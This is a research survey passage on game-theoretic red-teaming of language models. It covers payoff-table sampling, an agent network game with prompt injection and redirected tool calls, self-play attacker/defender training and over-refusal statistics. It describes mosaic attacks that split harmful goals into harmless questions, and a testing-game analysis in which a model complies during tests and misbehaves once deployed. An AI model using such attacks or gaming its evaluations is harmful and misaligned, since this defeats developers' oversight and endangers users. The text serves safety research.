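Lanier and colleagues use these ideas in a method called Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling. It can replace the step in PSRO that fills the payoff table:

1. Describe each policy with a short list of numbers, such as a summary of its actions in 32 fixed situations. A simple label for each policy also works.
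2. Train several small neural networks on every entry measured so far, and use them to predict the rest. If the networks disagree about an entry, the prediction is uncertain.
3. Solve many plausible versions of the table to estimate how often each policy appears in an equilibrium. Give each untested entry a score by multiplying the estimated probabilities of its two policies by the uncertainty of the prediction.
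4. Test the entry with the highest score. About 15% of the time, test a random entry instead.

Step 3 mixes its probabilities with a uniform distribution, so a policy can still be tested when the current solutions never use it. The random tests are included because a new attacker may act like a weak one in all 32 situations and still do severe damage elsewhere. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule that uses only descriptions and past results can miss such an attacker unless it tests every entry. Random tests will eventually find it, but perhaps not within a small budget.

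They tested the method in PSRO runs on two artificial general-sum games with 21 policies per player. In the latent-quality game, the payoffs depend on a hidden number for each policy. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides five soldiers among three fields. The pools grew from 3 to 14 policies per player over twelve iterations. In each iteration, a method could test about 5% of the current payoff table, for a total of 256 simulator runs, about a third of the 784 needed for the final payoff table. The next table shows average exploitability over 16 random seeds, measured against all 21 policies.

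| Method | Runs | Latent-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Information-gain search | 256 | 0.113 | 0.276 |
| Random tests, one flat value elsewhere | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Progressive sampling | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |
| Full table | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The new method did best among those with 256 runs. Its apparent advantage over the full table in the latent-quality game was not statistically significant, and the full table was clearly better in Colonel Blotto. The mixtures in Colonel Blotto use about 12 policies per player, so 360 of the 441 entries in the full game matter and fewer runs can be saved. Predicting the untested entries accounted for 62% of the improvement over a baseline that tests random entries and gives all the others the same value. The choice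 of tests accounted for the other 38%.

The latent-quality game is a favourable case because the descriptions given to the neural networks included the hidden number that determines the payoffs, and the payoffs follow a very simple pattern. When Lanier and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random numbers in a separate comparison over five seeds, exploitability rose from 0.045 to 0.060, slightly worse than the 0.053 of minimum-regret-first search.

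The comparison with progressive sampling is also less informative than it looks. One version's published schedule starts with 294 samples per entry, far more than this budget allowed, so that version could not rule anything out. With an average of 100 tests per entry, two versions performed about as well as the new method. Progressive sampling therefore better suits an analyst who has a fast simulator and wants a guarantee for the whole table.

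### Networks of language-model agents

Lanier and colleagues also introduce the Agentic Network Security Game, which adapts CyGym to networks of language-model agents. The attacker tries to make agents pursue its goals, either through indirect prompt injection or by redirecting one of an agent's tool calls. With indirect prompt injection, the agent carries out a planted instruction as well as its normal task, so its user may notice nothing. Redirecting a tool call does more damage but is easier to detect because the legitimate output goes missing. A subverted agent can pass planted instructions on to others.

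The defender can audit an agent, give it a new prompt, reset it or cut its connections. An audit gives only a noisy signal, and a reset erases the agent's context. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe the agents to learn which ones it still controls. The game is general-sum, like CyGym.

In the experiment, Lanier and colleagues used a fixed pool of seven policies per player. They had already measured the payoffs for six policies on each side, which left 13 of the 49 entries to test. Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling reached its lowest exploitability after one new test. With tests chosen at random and the other entries predicted in the same way, it needed four. This is good evidence for the scoring rule, because only the choice of tests differed.

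Trained on 36 measured entries, the neural networks predicted the other 13 less accurately than a plain average did. The researchers therefore used a simpler model, which assumes that some policies generally do better than others. In CyGym, choosing tests at random worked about as well as choosing them by score, so most of the benefit came from prediction. In Cyberwheel, another network simulator, the method had no advantage because random variation between runs was larger than the differences between policies.

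The exploitability figures for the agent game measure only how much a player could gain by switching to one of the seven policies in the pool, so a newly trained attacker, or a person who writes a new prompt injection, might still gain much more. The game also represents each agent only by whether it is benign or malicious and how old its context is, so the results don't show how easily a particular language model would follow planted instructions.

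An analyst checking a new attacker against a finished defence needs to test it only against the defender policies in the current mixture, because the others don't affect its expected payoff. If the mixture uses two of the seven defences, two new payoff entries are enough to show whether the attacker gains, provided that each entry averages enough runs and the tests score the attacker's successes correctly.

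## The game between a developer's red team and its model

To apply these methods to a deployed language model, an analyst first has to decide who the players are. Discussions of red-teaming often conflate three games: the outside-attacker game, the release game, and the testing game. The model is a player only in the testing game, while in the other two it is a strategy that the developer chooses.

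| | Outside-attacker game | Release game | Testing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Developer and outside attackers | Red team and trainers | Tester and model |
| Strategies | A safeguarded model; a plan for choosing prompts | A set of attacks; a change to the model | A set of tests and a deployment rule; a rule for when to misbehave |
| Order of moves | Developer deploys, then attackers study the model | The two sides alternate from release to release | Tester sets tests, model responds, tester decides on deployment, model acts in use |
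| Payoffs | Attackers gain from harmful help; developer loses from it and from refusing ordinary users | Red team gains from successful attacks; trainers gain from failed attacks and useful replies | Tester gains from good behaviour in use and loses from bad; model gains from pursuing its own aims in use |

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, give a simple version of the outside-attacker game. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt or series of prompts that gets past the model's safeguards, earns the attacker 1 and the defender −1. Every other outcome earns both players 0. The game is therefore zero-sum, but it leaves out the ordinary users a developer loses when its model refuses too much. The red team serves as the attacker's oracle, not as a player. It searches for a best response on the developer's behalf, so its results are only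 as good as its imitation of real attackers.

In the release game, the red team and the trainers work for the same developer, but they have opposed payoffs to help find failures. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained at the same time as a collection of defender models. According to *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks spread over several messages, OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6.

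The result of such a loop can depend heavily on how attacks are scored. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in three rounds. Over those rounds, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but its average harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. On five attacks kept out of training, the defender's average harm score fell from about 0.48 for the original model to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after successive rounds. *CHASE* interprets the shrinking gains as a sign of convergence, though they could also mean that the attacker had stopped finding new weaknesses.

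The testing game needs a different analysis because the model may behave well only while someone is testing it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a developer runs 1,000 tests and deploys the model for 10,000 uses only if it passes every test. A model that misbehaved at random 1% of the time would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing.

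A strategic model would choose its rate of misbehaviour. If it can't tell tests from real use and gains only from misbehaving in use, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, after which it misbehaves about ten times. If compliant use is worth even a thousandth as much to it as misbehaviour, the same formula gives a best rate of zero. But if something in real use occasionally reveals that the tests are over, the model may do best to comply in every test and wait, and adding tests then reveals nothing. (None of this requires a model to have desires. It only has to behave as though it reasoned strategically.)

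That problem is partly one of measurement, and better attack prompts don't solve it. Researchers who train attackers and defenders against each other are studying the release game, and they hope their results carry over to outside attackers.

### Deploying first

In the outside-attacker game, the developer releases a model and attackers can then study it for months. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and plays a best response. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) describes the standard security version, in which the attacker observes the defender's strategy, which may be randomised, and then picks one target.

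The four-asset game becomes a Stackelberg game if the attacker learns the defender's plan before striking. The best fixed plan, guarding A, still loses 4. The best mixture, guarding A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, still loses only 2.4 on average, because the attacker knows the probabilities but not which asset is guarded that day.

In a general-sum game, committing to a mixture can reduce the defender's loss. In the version where the defender loses 12 if A is stolen, the equilibrium loss was 3. A defender who commits to guarding A slightly more than 60% of the time makes B the attacker's only best target and loses just over 2.4. This reduction depends on knowing the attacker's payoffs, since an attacker who strikes A anyway does nearly twice as much damage.

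Mixing doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees the outcome of the random draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that the defender's expected result is then an average of the results of fixed plans, so it can't be better than the best of them. In the zero-sum four-asset game, that average would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8, which is worse than always guarding A. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that in practice followers see the leader's actual move more often than its mixture. The defender in Han and Zhu's model also commits to one reply at a time, and the attacker reads each reply before choosing the next prompt.

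### Can a deployed model mix?

A language model usually samples its words at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. This randomness protects the model much less than a hidden guard protects the four assets, because an attacker can ask again and keep the best answer. If a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success.

Trying different attacks has a similar effect. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models with ten multi-turn attack strategies for each harmful request. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B model, 50.7% of individual attacks succeeded, but at least one of the ten succeeded for 94.9% of requests.

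A developer could instead randomise over whole defences, for example by assigning each account to one of several differently trained models. This would be a mixture in the game's sense if attackers couldn't tell which model they faced, couldn't easily open new accounts and risked something with each failed attempt. Otherwise they could keep probing until they met the weakest model. Mixing makes more sense for scarce safeguards, such as human reviewers. Like the single guard, reviewers can't cover everything, and an attacker may not know in advance which conversations they will read.

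A model reads the prompt before it answers, unlike a guard, who must choose which asset to protect before the attack. If the prompt contains all the relevant information, some reply to it is best regardless of how often attackers send it, so the model doesn't need to randomize.

### The Self-RedTeam theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use this order of moves in Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model learns to play both attacker and defender. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt. The proof relies on five premises:

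1. The game is zero-sum. A reward model scores each prompt and reply between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it.
2. The scores are correct. Unsafe replies get −1, and safe ones get 0 or more.
3. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal is safe and scores 0.
4. The attacker can send any prompt.
5. The two policies are exactly in equilibrium.

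In equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe reply. If it gave one to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. An equilibrium attacker does at least this well, so the defender's equilibrium score would also be −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so it would not be playing a best response.

Training starts from seed requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites some of them, disguising the harmful ones and making the harmless ones look suspicious. After the defender replies, a classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.

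The method made models considerably safer, but many attacks still succeeded. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. For a defender trained on fixed attacks, with the same extra training in ordinary conversation, the rate was 50.5%. In another test, the Self-RedTeam model answered 96.3% of harmless requests, compared with 95.6% for the original model.

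The reduction of up to 95% that Liu and colleagues report is relative, and the starting rate can be low. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's rate on plain harmful requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. After training, the three Qwen models still failed 62% to 80% of the time against X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several messages.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used its most common tactic in no more than 30%.

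### Testing the premises

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. A defender close to equilibrium may still be unsafe. Suppose neither player could gain more than 0.05 by switching strategies. Refusing everything would score 0, so the defender's average score must be at least −0.05. The attacker could lower it by at most another 0.05, to −0.10 at worst. On a harmful prompt where the best safe reply scores 0, the defender could therefore still reply unsafely 10% of the time, and an attacker who can retry would soon succeed. The developer also cannot confirm that the possible gain from switching is as small as 0.05, because a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on it.

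The attacker used in training is also much more limited than the one in the proof. It starts from a given request, has to preserve that request's intent and sends a single message. Liu and colleagues reinterpret such restrictions as limits on which policies are allowed, so the equilibrium defender is safe only against attackers that stay within those limits.

In their paper on multi-message attacks, La Malfa and colleagues show why judging each message separately is not enough. In what they call a mosaic attack, a user splits a harmful goal into questions that are each harmless. The final question might come from a student or from someone who has already collected the other pieces. A defender that sees only that question must treat both users alike, so it can't be both perfectly safe and helpful to the student.

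They prove that no fixed number of recent messages is enough in general, because the crucial piece may have come earlier. A running record of which pieces the user has collected can solve the problem in their model. With *m* pieces, the record may need to distinguish 2<sup>*m*</sup> situations, which takes only *m* bits of memory. Recognising which pieces matter is harder. When a prompt leaves the user's intent unclear in this way, the best reply also depends on how often malicious users send it, so the defender can no longer ignore the attacker's strategy.

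The premise that a safe reply always exists is reasonable when a chatbot is asked to help with a crime. It is less reasonable when an agent is halfway through a task and stopping may do damage, or when a person urgently needs medical information.

The reward model's accuracy is harder to establish. If it scores some harmful replies as safe, the defender can give those replies at equilibrium without penalty. Liu and colleagues offer good evidence that their gains aren't just due to the classifier used in training. The gains also appeared with other judges, and training with a different classifier further improved 8 of 11 safety measures.

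Elsewhere, the choice of judge matters a great deal. Wen and colleagues used the classifier Qwen3Guard for both training and most of their evaluation. With this judge, training cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from the HarmBench collection from 25.0% to 1.9%. In a separate test of plain HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. Other settings may have differed between the tests, but the original model's scores were almost the same in both.

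### Refusing everything

A defender that refuses every request can satisfy the theorem. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a defender is in equilibrium with an attacker who sends only prompts for which no reply scores better than a refusal. The defender gains nothing by answering those prompts, and the attacker can't lower a refusal's score below 0.

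An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers all others well, is also in equilibrium with an attacker who sends only harmful prompts. Both equilibria have a value and an exploitability of 0, so an auditor who saw only those figures couldn't tell a useful model from a useless one.

This criticism applies more to the game in the theorem than to the one Liu and colleagues use in training. Their training reward penalises the defender for refusing harmless requests, and the attacker can win by provoking such a refusal. A defender that refused everything could therefore earn more reward by answering the harmless half of the requests.

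To reconcile the training game with the theorem, Liu and colleagues exclude defenders that refuse harmless requests. But the proof can then no longer rely on a defender that refuses everything. It requires a defender that refuses only harmful requests, and therefore the assumption that the defender can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

In practice, adversarial training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested another adversarial training method, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the share of harmless requests it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. In the mosaic experiments, training a Gemma model lowered the success rate of attacks based on WildJailbreak requests from 42.1% to 36.2% but raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.1% to 10.6%.

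The mosaic paper by La Malfa and colleagues therefore proposes instead choosing, from the defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful in the worst case. A less strict version would let the developer set a maximum failure rate. Either way, the payoff table needs results for harmless requests as well as attacks.

### When one model plays both sides

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share all their parameters, so a training step for one also changes the other. When a jailbreak succeeds, part of the update reinforces the attack, while another part is meant to remove the weakness it exploited. When the defender resists, the update makes the model less likely to write that attack again. La Malfa and colleagues argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the two roles can settle into agreement, leaving the defender with too little pressure to improve. In double oracle terms,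 the attacker's oracle gets weaker because it can't optimize its response independently of the defender.

Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a separate small add-on for each role. They tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests:

| Attack success rate | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam attacker against original model | 18% | 9% |
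| Anchored attacker against original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam attacker against anchored defender | 6% | 6% |
| Anchored attacker against Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The anchored attackers were clearly stronger, but the benefit to the defender depended on the model's size. On WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, the anchored 3B defender failed 12.2% of the time, against 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. With 14B models, Self-RedTeam did slightly better, failing 11.6% of the time against 13.1% for the anchored defender. The experiment also replaced full training with small add-ons, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing parameters.

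### Safe on average or on every prompt

Wen and colleagues raise a subtler objection to the theorem. The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models randomise their replies. With random replies, a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0.

Suppose a safe answer to some prompt scores 0.5 and an unsafe answer scores −1. A defender that answers safely two thirds of the time and unsafely otherwise averages 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 = 0. This can be part of an equilibrium in which the attacker always sends a different prompt, which the defender refuses. The attacker wouldn't gain by switching to the first prompt, and the defender has no incentive to handle that prompt better because the attacker never sends it.

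*MAGIC* rules this out by using subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept that requires the defender to give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every reply the defender might give must then score at least as well as refusing, so every reply is safe. This guarantee is stronger, but it follows almost directly from assuming a defender that always picks a best reply, and the hard part is training such a defender.

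*MAGIC* uses separate attacker and defender models and trains them in turn, freezing one while it trains the other. It keeps only the latest version of each, whereas PSRO keeps a pool. On adversarial WildGuardTest prompts, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, as measured by the classifier used in training. The 14B model became less useful. It answered 88.8% of harmless requests in one test, down from 93.6%, and its win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

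Removing parts of the method shows what the game contributes. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak.

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Full *MAGIC* | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The full method let through more attacks than either simpler version, but it refused fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. Someone who looked only at attack success rates would conclude that the game made the model worse.

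### Payoffs that are not opposites

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the training game shouldn't be zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whenever the defender scores badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. The attacker then has little reason to look for real jailbreaks.

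AdvGame gives the attacker a more specific goal. The attacker gains if the defender complies when the original request is harmful, or avoids answering when it is harmless. The attacker therefore tries to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models and uses a judge that compares two replies instead of scoring each one alone.

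Both players also receive a penalty for moving too far from their original models, which gives the game a unique equilibrium. The penalty also leaves the equilibrium defender with some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of giving any reply its original model might have given, including a harmful one.

Paulus and colleagues observe that the defender's best policy doesn't depend on the attacker, because the defender can choose the best reply to each prompt separately. In practice the attacker still matters, because the defender learns only from the prompts it receives. When the defender was trained against an attacker that never learned to jailbreak, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the full method. On HarmBench the difference was small, 5.1% against 4.7%.

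Changing the payoffs explains only part of AdvGame's advantage. One version kept the new payoffs and separate models but scored replies one at a time and used a training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's. It reached 14.9% on HarmBench, not much better than Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. The full method's 4.7% therefore comes largely from its judge and training procedure. AdvGame didn't avoid over-refusal either. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8%, although it answered slightly more harmless requests than before in another test.

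All four studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts, and all four included Self-RedTeam. The table gives the attack success rates they reported.

| Study | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Study's own alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | – |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |

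The results for Self-RedTeam range from 41.1% to 72.6%, and even the original model's results vary by 20 points. The studies used different judges and test settings. Paulus and colleagues, for instance, asked GPT-4o whether a reply was harmful, not whether the model had refused. Comparisons within a row are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between rows. A developer who fills a payoff table with results from different releases has the same problem if the judge or test settings changed between releases.

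## Red-teaming loops run on language models

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame each train the current attacker against the current defender. PSRO would keep earlier versions of both, test every attacker against every defender, and use the results to choose opponents for the next round of training. Researchers ran this whole loop on language models in 2023, but most of the later systems described here use only parts of it.

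### The Red Teaming Game

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied PSRO directly to language models with 3 billion parameters. In their Red Teaming Game, an attacker and a defender converse for three exchanges. The first prompt comes from a human-written dataset, and the attacker writes the other two. A separate model scores each reply for toxicity, with positive scores for harmful replies. The attacker earns this score plus a bonus for varied attacks. The defender earns the negative of the attacker's reward, so the game is zero-sum.

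Each pool starts with one model, and every iteration adds a new attacker and a new defender by the usual PSRO steps. Every new attacker starts from the same model, already fine-tuned to write offensive prompts, and trains on about 20,000 conversations.

Both sides became much stronger. The success rate of a fixed set of human-written prompts fell from 52% against the first defender to 1% against the last. In the later exchanges, the last attacker succeeded about 70% of the time against the untrained defender, compared with 40% for the untrained attacker. The last attacker succeeded about 10% of the time against the last defender, which was therefore still about ten times as likely to fail against an attacker trained alongside it as against the human-written prompts.

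Ma and colleagues also trained models against a single fixed opponent, and the models' results against that opponent overstated their strength. One such defender held average toxicity to −9.65 against its training opponent, but an attacker from the PSRO run raised it to +7.43. An attacker trained against a fixed defender reached +10.02 against that defender but only −6.90 against a defender from the PSRO run.

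The PSRO attackers varied in strength on models not used in their training. In the third exchange with Zephyr-7B, the attacker from iteration 12 succeeded 56% of the time. The attacker from iteration 5 succeeded 23% of the time, about the same as an attacker trained against one fixed defender (24%). On the safer Llama-2-70B, the rates were 13% for the iteration 12 attacker and 3% for each of the other two. An analyst who stopped after five iterations would have had little reason to think the game had produced a better attacker than training against a fixed defender.

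### What an exploitability of 0.8 means

Exploitability, the sum of what the two sides could gain by switching strategies, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 units of toxicity over the 15 iterations. Ma and colleagues conclude that the loop had reached an approximate equilibrium. Whether they are right depends on which strategies each side could switch to, and the paper is inconsistent about this.

The background section of the paper's supplement defines exploitability against an oracle's best response, which could be a new policy. But the paper's definition of equilibrium in the restricted game considers only mixtures over the pools, and the supplement's procedure for computing exploitability takes the pools and a uniform mixture over them as input, with no training step. This suggests each side could switch only to policies already in its pool.

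In round 3 of the double oracle run on the four-asset game, each player can choose only between A and C. If both choose each with equal probability, either could gain 1 by switching to A every time, so exploitability within the pools is 2. True exploitability is 3, because the attacker could gain 2 by striking B, which is outside the pools, and the defender could still gain 1.

However, the reported curve starts at 6.2, although exploitability within the pools must be 0 at the start, when each pool has a single policy. The curve may begin after the first new policies joined, or it may compare each mixture with newly trained responses. Under either definition, 0.8 is only a lower bound on how much the two sides could gain, and a particularly weak one if the comparison stayed within the pools.

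Ma and colleagues also prove that their method converges to an approximate equilibrium, but the proof describes a different way of updating each player's strategy. Slightly simplified, the rule is

*π*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *α*<sub>*t*</sub>) *π*<sub>*t*</sub> + *α*<sub>*t*</sub> (*b*<sub>*t*</sub> + *e*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *π<sub>t</sub>* is the player's strategy after *t* iterations, *b<sub>t</sub>* is its response to the opponent, *e<sub>t</sub>* is a random error and *α<sub>t</sub>* is a step size that shrinks over time. Each player therefore moves a little towards its newest response, as in fictitious play. The published algorithm instead computes a new mixture from the payoff table in every iteration, so the mixture can jump from one policy to another.

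The proof also requires the weight on the diversity bonus to shrink to zero and the errors to average out. A learner that keeps missing the same kind of attack makes a systematic error, which doesn't average out. Even if all the conditions held, the result would apply only in the limit of infinitely many iterations and would give no bound after 15.

### Which steps later loops keep

Three systems from 2026 show how far red-teaming loops can depart from PSRO. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a system developed at Microsoft that trains one attacker and one defender in turn. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains four attackers that hide weaknesses in code and four defenders that review it. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents an arena in which any attacker can face any defender, but it trains neither.

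| | Pool | Payoff table | Opponents | New response | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO | Every policy so far | Every pair | Drawn from a mixture that the meta-solver chooses | A new policy | Small gains or end of budget |
| Ma and colleagues | Every model so far | Every pair | Drawn from a mixture that the meta-solver chooses | A new model | 15 iterations in the reported run |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | One model per side | None | The latest model | More training for the same model | Rewards level off or steps run out |
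| Pahwa and colleagues | Four models per side | None, only running ratings | All four current opponents | More training, with the weakest model replaced every 50 rounds | End of budget |
| Shen and colleagues | Whatever users connect | Pairs the operator chooses | One per run | None, though hints can help a player adapt | The operator's choice |

### How attacks lose their variety

AdvGRPO corresponds to PSRO with a meta-solver that puts all its probability on the latest opponent. AdvGRPO uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at the same request and reinforces those that score above their average. The attacker trains for ten steps while the defender stays fixed, and then they swap.

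During this training, the attacker tends to settle on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests. The defender learns to resist those but improves less on others. Its failure rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on the Do-Anything-Now benchmark. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks may explain this. The lack of a pool can't be the whole explanation, though, because AdvGame also trains one attacker and one defender, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list its failure rate on Do-Anything-Now as 10.3%.

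The listed figures may come from different test conditions, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues take the AdvGame results from Paulus and colleagues, but they list a failure rate of 85.9% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, where Paulus and colleagues reported 69.6%.

Two attempts to restore variety did not solve the problem. A bonus for less predictable text helped slightly but was hard to tune. Another technique kept the wording varied, but the attacker's main strategy stayed the same. Both work on individual tokens (words or parts of words), and an attacker can phrase the same strategy in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies instead, or training against a varied pool of defenders, which would bring the method closer to PSRO.

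The attacker's starting strength also affected how safe the defender became. When both models started without preparation, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new attacks. Attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 32.1% of the time against defenders trained this way, compared with 21.8% when the attacker had some training beforehand. These results cover three random seeds and varied a lot between them. A larger attacker also produced a safer defender.

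Trained attackers succeed more often than models that merely lack safeguards. In multi-turn attacks on GPT-4.1, the best AdvGRPO attacker succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests. Models that had lost their refusals but had no attacker training succeeded on between 11% and 55% when given the same kind of instructions. In PSRO terms, an oracle needs training against the particular defence, even if it never refuses to attack.

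Pahwa and colleagues saw the same narrowing with one attacker and one defender, so they use a group of four on each side. Each attacker faces all four current defenders, and its reward depends on the defenders' average performance, so it can't succeed by exploiting only one of them. Every 50 rounds, the program removes the model with the lowest combined score for results and distinctiveness and replaces it with a slightly altered copy of a surviving model or a blend of two survivors.

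This keeps some variety for a fixed amount of computation, but the group doesn't retain old attacks. PSRO never deletes a policy, so an old attack can regain probability if defenders become vulnerable to it again. In a group of four that all keep changing, a discarded attack no longer affects training unless another attacker rediscovers it. Pahwa and colleagues therefore also test their defenders against earlier opponents.

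A defender's reward keeps rising if its attacker stops improving, so a rising reward can reflect either a stronger defence or a stalled attack. A reward that levels off is just as ambiguous. AdvGRPO's rewards settled after about 500 steps, when the attacker was also settling on a few strategies. Pahwa and colleagues measure progress independently, using an attacker that takes no part in training.

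### Measuring every pair

Skipping the payoff table saves a lot of work. In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) argue for testing every attacker against every defender, as researchers already do in some military simulations. They acknowledge that this becomes expensive when each test calls a language model, and suggest testing a sample of opponents or predicting some results. Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling saves tests in the same way.

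In their proposal, a defender's score combines its results against all attackers. If that score is a plain average, it can hide a serious weakness. In the four-asset game, always guarding A gives the lowest average loss over the four strikes, 1.75, but an attacker who knows this can strike B and earn 4. A meta-solver would shift probability to that strike, and the next defender would have to guard against it.

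Raj and Deb also keep separate scores for different goals. An attacker should succeed without being easy to detect, and a defender should block attacks without refusing harmless requests. Separate scores avoid an arbitrary choice of weights and leave the developer with several good compromises. But the equilibria in this report require a single payoff for each player, so anyone computing an equilibrium still has to choose the weights.

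ACEA (Adversarial Co-Evolution Arena) makes it easier to fill a payoff table with models from different developers, because attackers and defenders connect through a simple web interface and don't have to reveal their code or parameters. In each round, the attacker sends a prompt to a target model. The defender can block or rewrite the prompt, or filter the target's reply, and a judge assesses the result.

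Shen and colleagues tested one attacker for 30 rounds per run against four defences on several targets. The table gives its success rates on three of those targets. The first column of rates averages three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Defence | Size of its model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage filter | Large | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Three-stage filter | Small | 0% | 0% | 0% |
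| One yes-or-no check | Large | 4.4% | 0% | 63.3% |
| One yes-or-no check | Small | 13.3% | 0% | 70.0% |

With the same weak defence, the attack success rate was 0% when the target was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% when it was Ministral 3B. The payoff therefore depends on the whole deployed system, including the model and its filters. A developer who replaces the model can't assume that old results for the filter still apply.

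A low attack success rate may not be due to the filter. In one run, the target refused all 30 attacks by itself, so a minimal filter had a perfect defence rate without blocking anything. ACEA therefore also reports an attributed defence rate, which counts only the attacks that the filter stopped. When the filter blocks a prompt, the arena still generates the target's reply but doesn't deliver it, so one attack can provide evidence for two entries in the payoff table, one for the target with its filter and one for the target alone. One attack can't provide both if the filter rewrites the prompt, because the target then answers only the rewritten version.

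The repeated runs also show how unreliable a single run can be. Attacks against the weakest defence on GPT-4o succeeded 20%, 0% and 20% of the time across three runs. If every attack had the same independent 13.3% chance of success, which is the average of those rates, a run of 30 would contain no successes only about 1.4% of the time. The attacker receives hints based on earlier rounds, so early results may affect later ones. If so, three runs of 30 rounds are more informative than one run of 90, because each gives the attacker a fresh start.

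Each entry also needs a full record of the test, as Shen and colleagues found. Their platform didn't store which model served as the target, so they had to infer it from request logs, with less certainty for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the other two models in the table. The GPT-4o tests also used the attacker in a different state from the rest, so combining these columns in one payoff table would treat two attackers as one.

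### Checking an attack by running it

The payoff table also depends on the judge. The toxicity model that Ma and colleagues trained gave two ordinary headlines about Donald Trump a score of 15, which they label "highly harmful". A widely used detector did not flag either headline. Ma and colleagues also found that their defender got a higher reward when it opened with a stock phrase and refused to answer. An equilibrium defense computed from such scores may avoid political news and still miss real harm.

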